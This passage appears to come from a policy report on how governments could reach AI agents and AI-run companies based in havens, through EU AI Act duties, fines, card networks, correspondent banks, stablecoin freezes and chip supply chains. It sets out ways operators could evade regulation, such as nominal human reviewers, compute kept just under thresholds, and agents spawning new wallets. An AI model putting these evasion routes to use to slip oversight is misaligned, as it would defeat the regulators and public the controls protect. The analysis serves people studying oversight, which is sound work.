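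Hiring is a "high-risk" use under the Act. To sell to the German employer, the company would have to assess the agent's risks, keep technical records and logs, make sure people can oversee the agent, and enter it in an EU database. The EU has postponed these duties. The company would also have to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative keeps the documents, answers officials' questions, and must resign if it has reason to think the company is breaking the Act. However, the representative doesn't have to hold any money from which officials could collect a fine.

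The largest fines, for banned practices, are €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. For most other breaches the limit is €15 million or 3 per cent. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. If the hiring company has a turnover of €10 million, the most it could pay for breaking the high-risk rules is €300,000. If 40 per cent of its sales are in the EU, losing that market would cost it €4 million a year in sales.

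The company can lose the contract even if it ignores European officials. The German employer has its own duties under the Act and a regulator nearby, so it has good reason to drop a supplier that officials have declared unlawful.

### Staying outside the definitions

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act may cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. They look for ways companies might reduce that cost while obeying the letter of the law, and call these "avoision", the term for conduct between avoidance and evasion.

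Some of these methods, such as having the recruiter in Singapore rewrite the agent's ranking, would take a company outside the Act altogether. A company might also put ordinary software between the AI and the European customer and argue that the customer never received any AI output.

A company could also rely on the Act's exemptions by describing commercial work as scientific research, or by releasing a system as open source while withholding what others would need to use it. But the open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems, so it would not help the hiring company.

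A company that accepts that the Act applies to it can still try to qualify for a category with lighter duties. It might present a tool for schools, which is a high-risk use, as a general-purpose model. It might also keep the computation used to train a model just below the threshold for stricter duties, or try to pass the provider's duties to a customer.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that these are hypotheses. In 2025 they found little documentation of companies doing any of this under the AI Act, and no court had interpreted the Act. They rely on parallels from other fields. In one, Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not cover its face recognition because the work happened on remote servers. A court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

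Putting a person between the agent and Europe also seems a poor fit for AI agents, which appeal mainly because they act on their own. A company that pays someone in Singapore to consider each decision loses much of the saving. If that person approves everything without reading it, a court could well decide that the agent's output reached Europe. Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers make this explicit.

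### Would companies apply EU rules everywhere?

The EU's influence would be much greater if companies that changed their products for Europe made the same change worldwide. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that a jurisdiction can set global standards this way under five conditions. It must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and stricter rules than other jurisdictions. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, and companies must find it impractical to make a separate version for that market.

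The EU has about 450 million fairly rich residents, so most companies that sell agents to the public will want to sell there. But a company can skip even a large market if its other markets are big enough, which is a realistic option for an American company with plenty of customers at home.

Enforcement capacity is harder to judge. The AI Act gives officials strong powers, including the power to order a system off the market, but they would still find it hard to inspect an agent that runs abroad and that its operator can change overnight. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and they may not all be equally willing. The technology regulation scholars Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of European privacy law.

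The AI Act is stricter than the law in most other places, so it broadly meets the third condition, unless the EU relaxes it much further.

Bradford's fourth condition is that rules apply to "inelastic" targets, which can't easily move to avoid them. Capital can leave a country when taxes rise, but few consumers move abroad because of Europe's product rules. The AI Act mostly applies according to where the customer is, so an agent that moves to a haven stays covered as long as it sells to Europeans. Taxes on profits are easier to avoid, because a company can book profits in another country without losing customers. The condition holds less well for models that a developer trains abroad and keeps in-house.

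AI agents meet the last condition least well. A carmaker may not want two production lines, but an online service can look up a customer's billing address and apply European settings only to Europeans. An operator could give German users a human contact, detailed records and a cautious agent, and give everyone else none of these. Some laws require no more than this. According to a law firm's note, RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026), Britain's Online Safety Act protects people in Britain and does not require platforms to restrict what users elsewhere can see.

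Rules about how developers train a model are more likely to spread. Training a large model twice is expensive, so a developer may prefer to build one that satisfies the strictest regulator. Some European requirements would then shape agents that run on that model in Brazil or Kenya. But Yew and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. A Brussels effect seems plausible for rules about training the underlying models but unlikely for most rules about what agents do.

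### What companies have done so far

Lancieri and colleagues give Apple as an example of a company complying everywhere, since it switched to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it. This fits Bradford's theory well, but a charging socket is a physical part, which is much harder to vary by country than software.

The same researchers point out that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some of their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Europeans get an older or reduced service, while customers elsewhere get the new one. The result is a form of separate European version, which EU lawmakers probably did not intend.

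OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI system answers doctors' clinical questions, withdrew altogether in April 2026. In a notice on its website, which the Spanish-language article *OpenEvidence* reproduces, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" in the EU and Britain, and named the AI Act among other rules. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports that 42 per cent of American physicians use OpenEvidence.

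OpenEvidence did withdraw, but the explanation comes from the company itself, which has an interest in how people read the decision. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* mentions that the notice also invited would-be users to make their voices heard, which suggests it was partly meant to pressure lawmakers. The AI Act cannot be the whole reason, because OpenEvidence also left Britain, where the Act does not apply. Medical software faces other rules in both places, and the company may have earned little there.

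OpenEvidence's departure also shows that a country can lose access to a product by making a strict rule. European doctors lost a tool that many of their American colleagues use. The effect on patients depends on how good the tool's answers were and what doctors used instead, and the withdrawal is not evidence about either.

### Comply, evade or leave

Lancieri and colleagues treat these choices as a game in three steps. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or extends its reach, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies can also leave the market.

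Within one country, the game can end in four ways. The government may not regulate at all. If it does, companies may comply and adapt their products, some may comply while others get away with evasion, or companies may withdraw, as Google did from China because of its censorship laws.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not part of their article, shows what pushes a company towards each outcome. Let *V* be the yearly profit a company makes in the market before compliance costs, and *C* the yearly cost of complying. If the company evades, let *q* be the share of that profit it expects to lose because officials block it, and *f* the fine it expects to actually pay. Complying is then worth *V* − *C*, evading is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *f*, and leaving is worth nothing. The company does better by complying than by evading when

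*C < qV + f*

The table uses invented figures and a compliance cost of €400,000 a year.

| Invented figures, € thousand a year | Comply | Evade | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large seller (*V* = 1,000), 10% expected loss from blocking, no collectable fine | 600 | 900 | 0 | Evade |
| Large seller, 50% expected loss from blocking, no collectable fine | 600 | 500 | 0 | Comply |
| Small seller (*V* = 300), 50% expected loss from blocking, no collectable fine | −100 | 150 | 0 | Evade |
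| Small seller, 50% expected loss from blocking, expected fine of 400 | −100 | −250 | 0 | Leave |

If officials cannot collect fines, they have to rely on the threat of blocking. That threat can persuade a large seller to comply, but a small seller would lose money by complying, so it keeps selling until someone stops it. Collectable fines would make the small seller leave. A regulator that wants small companies to comply rather than leave has to make compliance cheaper.

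When many countries regulate this way at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results. Different national regimes may coexist, with each country tolerating some evasion. Governments may agree on common rules. One powerful jurisdiction may set the standard for everyone, as in the Brussels effect. Or each country may insist on its own rules so firmly that companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

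They expect the last of these, softened by cooperation among allies. They think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term because governments treat AI as a matter of national power. This forecast is largely a judgement about politics. The model does not establish it, since the model lists the players' options but does not measure how much they value each one.

### Fining a company that has nothing in the country

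The best recent evidence on collecting fines comes from Britain, where the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act applies to websites with British users wherever the sites are based. It mainly concerns harmful content, not AI agents, but Ofcom has had to deal with the kind of company that an AI might run from a haven.

In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan, an American message board with no presence in Britain, for its assessment of the risks from illegal content on the site. 4chan did not reply. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for not providing the information and £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for failing to keep children away from pornography, with daily penalties added each time. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, answered the March fine with an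 AI-generated picture of a giant hamster and sent another when Ofcom asked for the money again in July, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington to stop it from applying the law to them. The judge dismissed the case in September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, is immune from most lawsuits in American courts (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States.

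The judge's remarks on that question were not encouraging for Ofcom, though. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by Byrne (2026), is hardly neutral, but it quotes the court's own statement that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and do not have to enforce foreign penalties in any case. Ofcom therefore won the lawsuit but is still no closer to collecting the money.

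4chan is not unusual among the providers Ofcom has fined. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's director of online safety, reported 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, in a letter to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2 per cent of the total. Griffiths explained that if a company has property in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise it has to find assets and people abroad, and then hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. Some companies had deliberately registered in places that publish little about them.

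The results are better when judged by behaviour instead of money. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, Tsai (2026) cites a report that Ofcom told another committee two weeks later that four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that a pornography provider had introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000. Byrne writes that about 200 American platforms received orders from Ofcom and only four refused, all of them his clients. He has every reason to play down Ofcom's power, which makes his account of so little open defiance more credible, although platforms that did not refuse may not have complied either.

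The low payment rate is also weak evidence about large companies, because Ofcom began with small, risky services, most of them overseas. When Ofcom demanded data on how many users had seen harmful content, Meta, TikTok and X challenged the demands in the High Court in London and lost in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Companies with offices and advertisers in Britain cannot ignore such demands as 4chan can, so they have to win in court to avoid complying.

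In serious cases Ofcom can go further and ask a court to order payment, advertising or internet companies to withdraw their services from a site or block access to it. But Griffiths writes that it can do this only while the site is still breaking the law. A site that ignores its fine can therefore avoid such an order by blocking British visitors, although Ofcom can still try to collect the debt. Ofcom would like Parliament to allow these orders for unpaid fines alone, and to let an order cover copies of a site without a new court case each time. The second change would matter a great deal for AI agents, because an operator can relaunch one under another name in minutes.

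Byrne objects that people can easily get around blocks with a VPN, which hides where they are. This is a fair point about a free message board, but it is less convincing for an agent that sells services to companies, because a German company hiring the agent needs an invoice, a contract and some way to justify the purchase to its auditors.

### American shield laws

Some American politicians want to go further and bar American courts from helping foreign regulators at all. One precedent is the SPEECH Act of 2010, which stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that don't meet American free-speech standards. Congress passed it unanimously, according to R Street Institute's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act*.

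The GRANITE Act, which Byrne first drafted, would extend this to other foreign rules about speech. Michael Rulli, a Republican congressman, introduced it in August 2026. Reason's *Foreign regulators are trying to censor Americans online* (2026) quotes its main clause, under which American courts could not enforce a judgment, fine, order or demand "enforcing a foreign censorship law". Americans could also ask a court to declare such a demand unenforceable. The Senate has its own version, and a separate House bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, has a similar aim. The GRANITE Act was still a proposal in mid-November, when Inserra's *The GRANITE Act* (2026) argued for it on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

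Wyoming came closer to passing its own version. Its House voted for one by 46 to 12 in February 2026, but the Senate did not take it up in time, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026). There is a working draft for 2027.

These bills would probably change less than either side suggests. American courts already have good grounds to refuse to enforce a British fine against 4chan. No American law can stop Britain from blocking a website in Britain, or the EU from seizing money that an American company keeps in Ireland. *GRANITE ACT* (Alexandersson, 2026), a commentary published on a Swedish internet-freedom site, makes the latter point and concludes that the bill might help small platforms but not large ones, which have European subsidiaries.

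It is also unclear how much of the AI Act would count as censorship. A rule about what a chatbot may say about politicians might, but a rule that a hiring agent must keep records of its decisions looks much more like ordinary product regulation. The company in the Marshall Islands therefore could not count on American legal protection even if it moved to Wyoming.

### Clearview AI and people who never bought anything

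The American company Clearview AI has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them. The people in the photographs are not its customers, and many of them live in Europe. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece fined it €20 million each in 2022 for breaking privacy law, and the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. There is no public sign that any of these regulators has collected the money. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová describes the case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing privacy rights, one that is going badly so far.

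Britain's fine of £7.5 million, also from 2022, is still in dispute. A tribunal cancelled it in 2023, partly because Clearview's customers were foreign police and government bodies, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025. The latest reported step is a Court of Appeal hearing on 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the campaign group Privacy International told the court that working for foreign police does not exempt a company from British privacy law. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, which matters because monitoring is one of the grounds on which British privacy law applies to companies abroad.

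Clearview also says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If so, the order would hurt Clearview far more than the fine, but someone would still have to enforce it in the United States, where the company is based.

Britain can at least cut 4chan off from its British visitors. Clearview, however, needs nothing from Europeans except their photographs, which it can download from anywhere. European regulators could shut it out of the European market completely, but that would not remove any faces from its database.

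### Which agents depend on the market

Restricting market access works best against agents that companies sell openly to other businesses. Those customers keep accounts, sign contracts and answer to regulators, so officials can find out which agents they use and make them stop. Agents sold to the public are somewhat harder to control, but most need an app store, advertising or a well-known website to find customers, and officials can put pressure on all of these. An operator that earns a good part of its income from such sales has little to gain from moving to a haven, because the rules apply where its customers are.

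Control is weaker when an intermediary sells the agent's work to the buyer. A German company that hires a consultancy in Singapore may receive a report without knowing that an agent in a third country wrote most of it. German officials could make the company ask, but the answer would depend on what the consultancy knows and is willing to admit. Such cases could become more common as companies let their own agents choose suppliers, since an agent told to find the cheapest translation or market research may not check who does the work.

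The threat of losing market access does not deter people who run agents to steal passwords or flood an election with false stories. These operators still have to pay for computing power and usually want to convert stolen or earned money into a form they can spend, so officials have to look for them through those transactions.

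## Banks and payment networks as a way to reach agents based abroad

Most international payments pass through banks in a few financial centres or through a few card networks. Governments with authority over those banks and networks can therefore obstruct a business without identifying its owner.

### One payment from Germany to a small island

Suppose a German manufacturer owes $10,000 to an AI-run company with an account at the Bank of Marshall Islands. The manufacturer's bank and the island bank hold no accounts with each other, so they need correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments for them in the correspondent's own currency. The island bank's correspondent is First Hawaiian Bank in Honolulu, and in this example the German bank uses a correspondent in New York.

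| Step | What happens | Whose authorities can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The German bank takes $10,000 from the manufacturer's account | Germany, European Union |
| 2 | The New York bank takes $10,000 from the German bank's account | United States |
| 3 | The New York bank sends $10,000 to First Hawaiian through an American clearing system | United States |
| 4 | First Hawaiian adds $10,000 to the island bank's account | United States |
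| 5 | The island bank adds $10,000 to the company's account | Marshall Islands |

Three of the five steps take place at American banks, even if the buyer and seller have no other connection with the United States. The American government can order those banks to reject, freeze or report the payment, and fine them if they disobey. It needs to know only the name of the company or its bank, not who owns the company.

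A payment in euros could run through European banks instead, which would give European authorities similar power. But the dollar is hard to avoid in this example, because the Marshall Islands uses it as its currency.

### Customer checks and public lists

The mildest tool is a duty to ask questions. First Hawaiian does not know the AI-run company, which is a customer of the island bank. American law requires First Hawaiian to assess the foreign banks it serves, so it asks the island bank how it checks its customers, and sometimes asks about a particular payment. If the answers are poor, First Hawaiian can close the island bank's whole account, which may be cheaper than investigating. The island bank therefore has good reason to turn away a company that cannot show who controls it. This makes a bank account harder to get than the anonymous shell companies that Findley and colleagues were offered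 by email.

The Financial Action Task Force puts pressure on whole countries. Three times a year it updates a "grey list" of countries that have weak controls on money laundering and are working to fix them, and a "black list" of those that are not cooperating. It asks governments to take extra precautions with blacklisted countries, and some banks stop dealing with those countries. Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions, but foreign banks may ask more questions or stop doing business there.

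The best-known estimate of what grey-listing costs a country comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. It covers 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and uses a statistical method that selects the relevant controls from a long list, including growth, interest rates and credit ratings. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was grey-listed. The figures are quarterly, so a country with an annual GDP of $40 billion, or $10 billion a quarter, would lose about $760 million of inflows in a quarter.

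A newer estimate is much smaller. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. The study tried to separate the effect of the listing from adjustments that banks had already made while the country was under evaluation, which may explain part of the gap between the estimates. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because banks find it costly to rebuild correspondent relationships.

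These studies measure lost money but not whether crime fell. The evidence on havens is also weaker than the averages suggest. Kida and Paetzold cite an earlier study of 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 that found little systematic effect on their banking business. In February 2021 the grey list included the Cayman Islands, Panama and Mauritius, all of which continued to attract foreign companies.

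### Cutting off a bank

Section 311 of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act is a much stronger tool. It lets the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) declare a foreign bank, a type of transaction or an entire country to be "of primary money laundering concern". FinCEN must have reasonable grounds and consult other departments, but it does not need a conviction. It can then require American banks to keep extra records or, at the extreme, forbid them to hold correspondent accounts for the target. It can also make them check that other foreign banks are not passing on the target's payments.

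Few American banks have to carry out such an order. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) estimates that about 78 banks, less than 1 per cent of the country's banks and credit unions, hold accounts for foreign banks.

The collapse of ABLV, a Latvian bank, shows how quickly this tool can work. On 13 February 2018 FinCEN said it considered ABLV a money laundering concern and proposed to bar it from American correspondent accounts. The allegations included dealings connected with North Korea's weapons programme. Other banks often cut ties as soon as FinCEN proposes such a rule, according to *FinCEN Names Latvian Bank Primary Money Laundering Concern* (2018), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

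According to the European Central Bank (ECB, 2018), depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and ABLV lost access to dollar funding and could no longer make payments in dollars. On 19 February the Latvian regulator froze the bank's payments at the ECB's request, WealthBriefingAsia reported, and on 23 February the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail. The bank had collapsed within ten days. FinCEN eventually withdrew its proposed ban, which had never taken effect, because ABLV had lost its licence.

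ABLV was unusually vulnerable because it served many foreign customers who wanted dollars. A bank with mostly local business would probably have lasted longer. The speed of its collapse is also a reason for caution, since ABLV had no realistic chance to contest the finding before its customers left.

Secondary sanctions go further, because they can reach payments that involve no American bank. Suppose the United States has sanctioned the AI-run company, and the German manufacturer pays it in euros through a bank in Dubai. The United States can threaten to cut the Dubai bank off from its American correspondent banks if it handles the payment. The bank then has to choose between keeping one customer and keeping its dollar business. In December 2023 President Joe Biden authorised sanctions of this kind on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Foreign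 governments often resent such sanctions, because the payment may be legal where the bank operates. The United States also used foreign banks' dependence on American income to make them report tax information under FATCA.

Governments designed these tools to fight money laundering and terrorism and to pursue foreign policy. An AI-run company that sells an untested agent may have broken a safety rule without laundering any money, so Section 311 would be a poor fit. A government would probably need a new sanctions programme or a specific law, such as the one Hoel and Aguirre propose, which would cut AI-run companies off from banks.

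### Finding a seller's bank by buying something

Companies that sell to the public usually take cards, which creates another control point. A seller can accept Visa or Mastercard only through an "acquiring" bank that belongs to the network. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a cybercrime news site, the networks' contracts bar merchants from selling anything illegal in the buyer's country. A pharmacy in Russia therefore has to follow American drug law to take card payments from American buyers, even though no American inspector can visit it.

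Two studies of goods advertised by spam are the closest test of this control point on anonymous online sellers. In the first, *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected almost a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010. They grouped the websites by the sales organisation behind them, then tried to buy herbal remedies, non-prescription drugs, imitation watches and software. They used a different prepaid Visa card for each purchase, and the card issuer told them which bank had asked for the money.

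Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorised and 56 went through. Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised payments, and three of those banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and Saint Kitts, served the sellers behind more than 95 per cent of the spam. That percentage is a share of advertising, not revenue, and is based on the assumption that each sales organisation used the same banks for all its websites. The researchers found very few exceptions.

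The sellers could easily replace everything they used except their banks. A web address cost as little as a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. But most banks would not knowingly serve such sellers, and even a payment middleman needed at least five days to open an account. When the researchers bought from the main sellers again over the next four months, many had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

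### What happened when card networks acted

The follow-up study, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), tested whether closing these accounts would hurt the sellers. It combined the earlier purchases with new ones, for 676 attempts over about two years. The 429 successful orders involved 40 sales organisations and went through 30 banks. During the study, owners of drug and software brands began making their own test purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks. A network then told the seller's bank to act or face rising fines. In nearly every case, the account stopped working within 30 days.

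The researchers looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from a seller whose account had stopped working. The table combines their results by bank.

| Next purchase attempt | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
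| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Pharmacies mostly responded to complaints by changing banks. Purchases stopped no more often after a complaint than after an account closed for other reasons. Changing banks was still expensive, because banks that accept risky sellers commonly hold back 10 per cent of the sellers' revenue for three to six months. A seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million.

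The software sellers did much worse. Purchases stopped after 38 per cent of the complaints, although that is only six accounts out of 16. Sellers' messages support the figures. One organisation announced in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and it was closing until it found another, and a forum user later wrote that all such organisations had closed. A large software maker had pursued every seller and every replacement account, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to take them. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacy trade was bigger and more profitable.

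The surviving sellers adapted. Some pharmacies disguised drug sales as sales of groceries or cosmetics, and one software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car rental company. Others asked new customers for identity documents to keep investigators out. This put off real buyers too, and one marketer complained that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through. Some sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin instead, without success.

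Card networks do not always act this firmly. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* describes a company that Visa and Mastercard kept serving as it moved between banks, although customers were demanding their money back. McCoy (2016) later reported that rogue payment firms were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers. Nilson Report's *How Criminal Merchants Launder Card Payments* says the networks' problem with fraudulent merchants has worsened in recent years. The studies therefore show the effect that persistent complaints can have, rather than how card networks routinely act.

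A seller's AI agent could fill in hundreds of bank applications and invent a plausible business for each, while a brand owner's agents could make test purchases just as easily. But automation does not shorten the months for which a bank holds back a seller's money, so losing an account would still be costly.

### Offshore gambling after 2006

The United States had already tried something similar with offshore gambling. In 2006 Congress barred gambling companies from accepting payments for unlawful online bets, and regulators later required American banks and card networks to block those payments. The law did not punish players. Many of the companies were in places such as Gibraltar, Antigua and the Isle of Man, where American police had no power.

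PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company listed on the London stock exchange, left the American market that October. Most of its revenue came from Americans, and its shares had lost more than half their value in one day. PokerStars, a private company in the Isle of Man, stayed and took over many of the customers. In April 2011 American prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars and two rivals, alleging that they had disguised bets as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls from fake online shops. PokerStars then stopped serving Americans, and in 2012 it agreed to a $731 million settlement.

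The payment law drove out a listed company within weeks, but removing its private competitors took nearly five years and criminal charges. An AI-run company with no outside shareholders would be more like PokerStars. Antigua won a trade case over the American restrictions, but the arbitrators limited its retaliation to $21 million a year, far too little to make the United States change its policy.

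Levchenko and colleagues cited the gambling blocks as a precedent and proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks that served spammers. They thought officials could update a blacklist of these banks faster than sellers could find new ones. Blacklisting a bank could also make its honest merchants lose American customers.

### The Marshall Islands' one link to the dollar

The Marshall Islands lets foreigners set up companies that are hard to trace, but its own residents need ordinary banking. The IMF's *Mission Concluding Statement* (2025) notes that only one domestic bank has a correspondent bank in the United States, and calls the possible loss of that link a key vulnerability. Johnson's *Marshall Islands initiates move to monetary authority* describes the link, which runs through First Hawaiian, as the country's only link to the US Treasury.

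The Marshall Islands Journal's *BOMI to lose US bank link* reports that an American bank ended its relationship with the Bank of Marshall Islands in 2005 and American Express followed in 2006, after the United States introduced stricter oversight and heavy penalties. First Hawaiian later gave notice that it would leave too, but the relationship has continued. The IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands* (2018) attributed part of the pressure to the authorities' weak controls against money laundering.

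This dependence may already have influenced the country's laws. In 2018 the Marshall Islands planned to issue a national cryptocurrency, the Sovereign, as legal tender alongside the dollar. Xavier reports in *IMF Warns Marshall Islands Against Risks Of Adopting National Cryptocurrency* that the IMF urged it to reconsider, partly because the plan could make the country lose its last dollar correspondent bank. Parliament repealed the currency law in August 2025, in line with IMF advice. The repeal came seven years later, and the government may have had other reasons, but the case suggests that foreign governments can influence a haven through its banks without finding any of its companies.

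A similar warning could pressure the islands into recording who controls each company they register. It might work even if none of those companies had an account there, because it would threaten residents' payments. So far, though, the islands have kept their 2022 law on decentralised organisations.

The threat is hard to carry out. About 40,000 people live in the Marshall Islands, and cutting their bank off from the dollar would hurt them far more than it would hurt a foreign owner whose company banks in Singapore. The United States also has a missile-testing range there and helps fund the government, so it has reasons not to wreck the economy.

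### Honest customers and rival payment systems

Pressure on banks can hurt ordinary customers even when no government intends it. The number of correspondent banks serving Pacific banks has fallen since 2011 to "unsustainably low levels", according to the Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Pacific countries need those links for trade, tourism, humanitarian aid and money that relatives send home. A six-year project approved by the World Bank is now under way to preserve them in seven countries, including the Marshall Islands.

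Small countries suffer most because a correspondent bank may earn very little from a small island's bank, while failing to catch one criminal payment could bring a large fine. Extra rules about AI-run companies would add to the cost of checking each account, and a correspondent might respond by closing it. Regulators could reduce that risk by telling banks exactly what to ask, such as whether a named person can stop the company's payments.

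Heavy use of these powers also gives other governments a reason to build alternatives. Russia developed its own bank messaging system after Western politicians discussed in 2014 excluding it from SWIFT, the main international one. In 2015, China opened a system for cross-border payments in yuan. Neither system would help an AI-run company much if its customers were German firms that keep their money in euros and dollars. They would be more useful to a company that sold mainly to Russian or Chinese customers, or was backed by either government.

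### Stablecoins and the power to freeze them

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The German manufacturer could buy 10,000 tokens from an exchange and send them to the AI-run company's digital wallet. The transfer would skip the New York bank, First Hawaiian and the Bank of Marshall Islands. The company would need a bank or an exchange only to turn the tokens into ordinary money.

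Stablecoins still have a control point, because many issuers can freeze tokens in anyone's wallet, which stops the owner from sending them. In July 2024 one issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet belonging to Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate. Two months later Huione launched its own stablecoin, which it advertised as "unfreezable", according to FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025).

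FinCEN found that Huione had received at least $4 billion in criminal proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025, including money from online scams and North Korean thefts. It proposed to cut Huione off from American correspondent banks in May 2025 and issued the final ban in October. ABLV had collapsed in ten days, but Huione carried on, partly because much of its business did not need a correspondent bank. From 1 May to 17 June 2025, its wallets were involved in more than $10 billion of transactions in Tether, the largest stablecoin, though that total may count the same tokens several times as they moved.

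Huione also changed names. Its payment company lost its Cambodian licence in March 2025, and by November signs for a firm called H-Pay had replaced Huione's at its headquarters and several branches. A journalist who contacted a Huione hotline was told to use H-Pay's app. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from H-Pay in December, and in April 2026 Cambodia's central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence too.

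In June 2026 FinCEN proposed to extend the ban to H-Pay and to any "successor entity", meaning anyone who takes over Huione's assets or carries on its business under a new name. Regulators of AI-run companies would need a similar clause but might find it harder to use. FinCEN could link H-Pay to Huione through shared premises, a similar logo and the hotline, but an AI-run company might leave no such evidence. FinCEN had little idea how often successors would appear, so its cost estimate assumed a 50 per cent chance each year.

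The United States is also bringing foreign stablecoin issuers under its rules. Under the GENIUS Act of 2025, trading platforms may offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States only if the issuer can freeze tokens and obeys lawful orders to do so. Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report February 2026* (2026) describes an American bank regulator's proposal to implement the Act, including for certain foreign issuers that operate in the country. Many foreign issuers also have reason to cooperate because they keep much of their reserves in American government debt and need American firms to hold or trade it.

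If a stablecoin issuer refuses to freeze tokens but backs them with dollars in a bank, a government can freeze the bank account, and the tokens may then lose their value. Ordinary customers may also prefer a better-known stablecoin that they can easily exchange for cash.

Freezing works only after someone has identified the wallet, and an agent can create new wallets in seconds and move tokens between them at any hour. The spam sellers' failure with Bitcoin in 2012 is weak evidence about AI-run companies, because those sellers needed ordinary shoppers to learn an unfamiliar way to pay, and an agent buying from another agent doesn't have that difficulty.

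An AI-run company may also need ordinary money less than a human criminal does, because its main expense could be computing power. If a data centre accepted stablecoins, the company could earn and spend them without opening a bank account. Its owner may still want ordinary money, for example to buy a house.

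## Chips, data centres and models as points of control

An AI-run company could do without a bank if its data centre accepted stablecoins, but the data centre would still need a chip supplier. The most advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies, most of them in the United States or countries friendly to it. Since 2022 American officials have used this concentration to limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, which makes chips the best-tested control point in AI itself.

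### A short supply chain

| What an agent depends on | Leading suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chips | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chip factories | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Large cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |
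| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; Moonshot AI (open-weight) | United States; China |

The AI supply chain has the fewest suppliers at the top. ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips. Operators have more choice lower down, because many smaller companies rent out Nvidia chips and anyone can download an open-weight model. An operator can usually replace a cloud company that cuts it off, much more easily than a cloud company could replace Nvidia.

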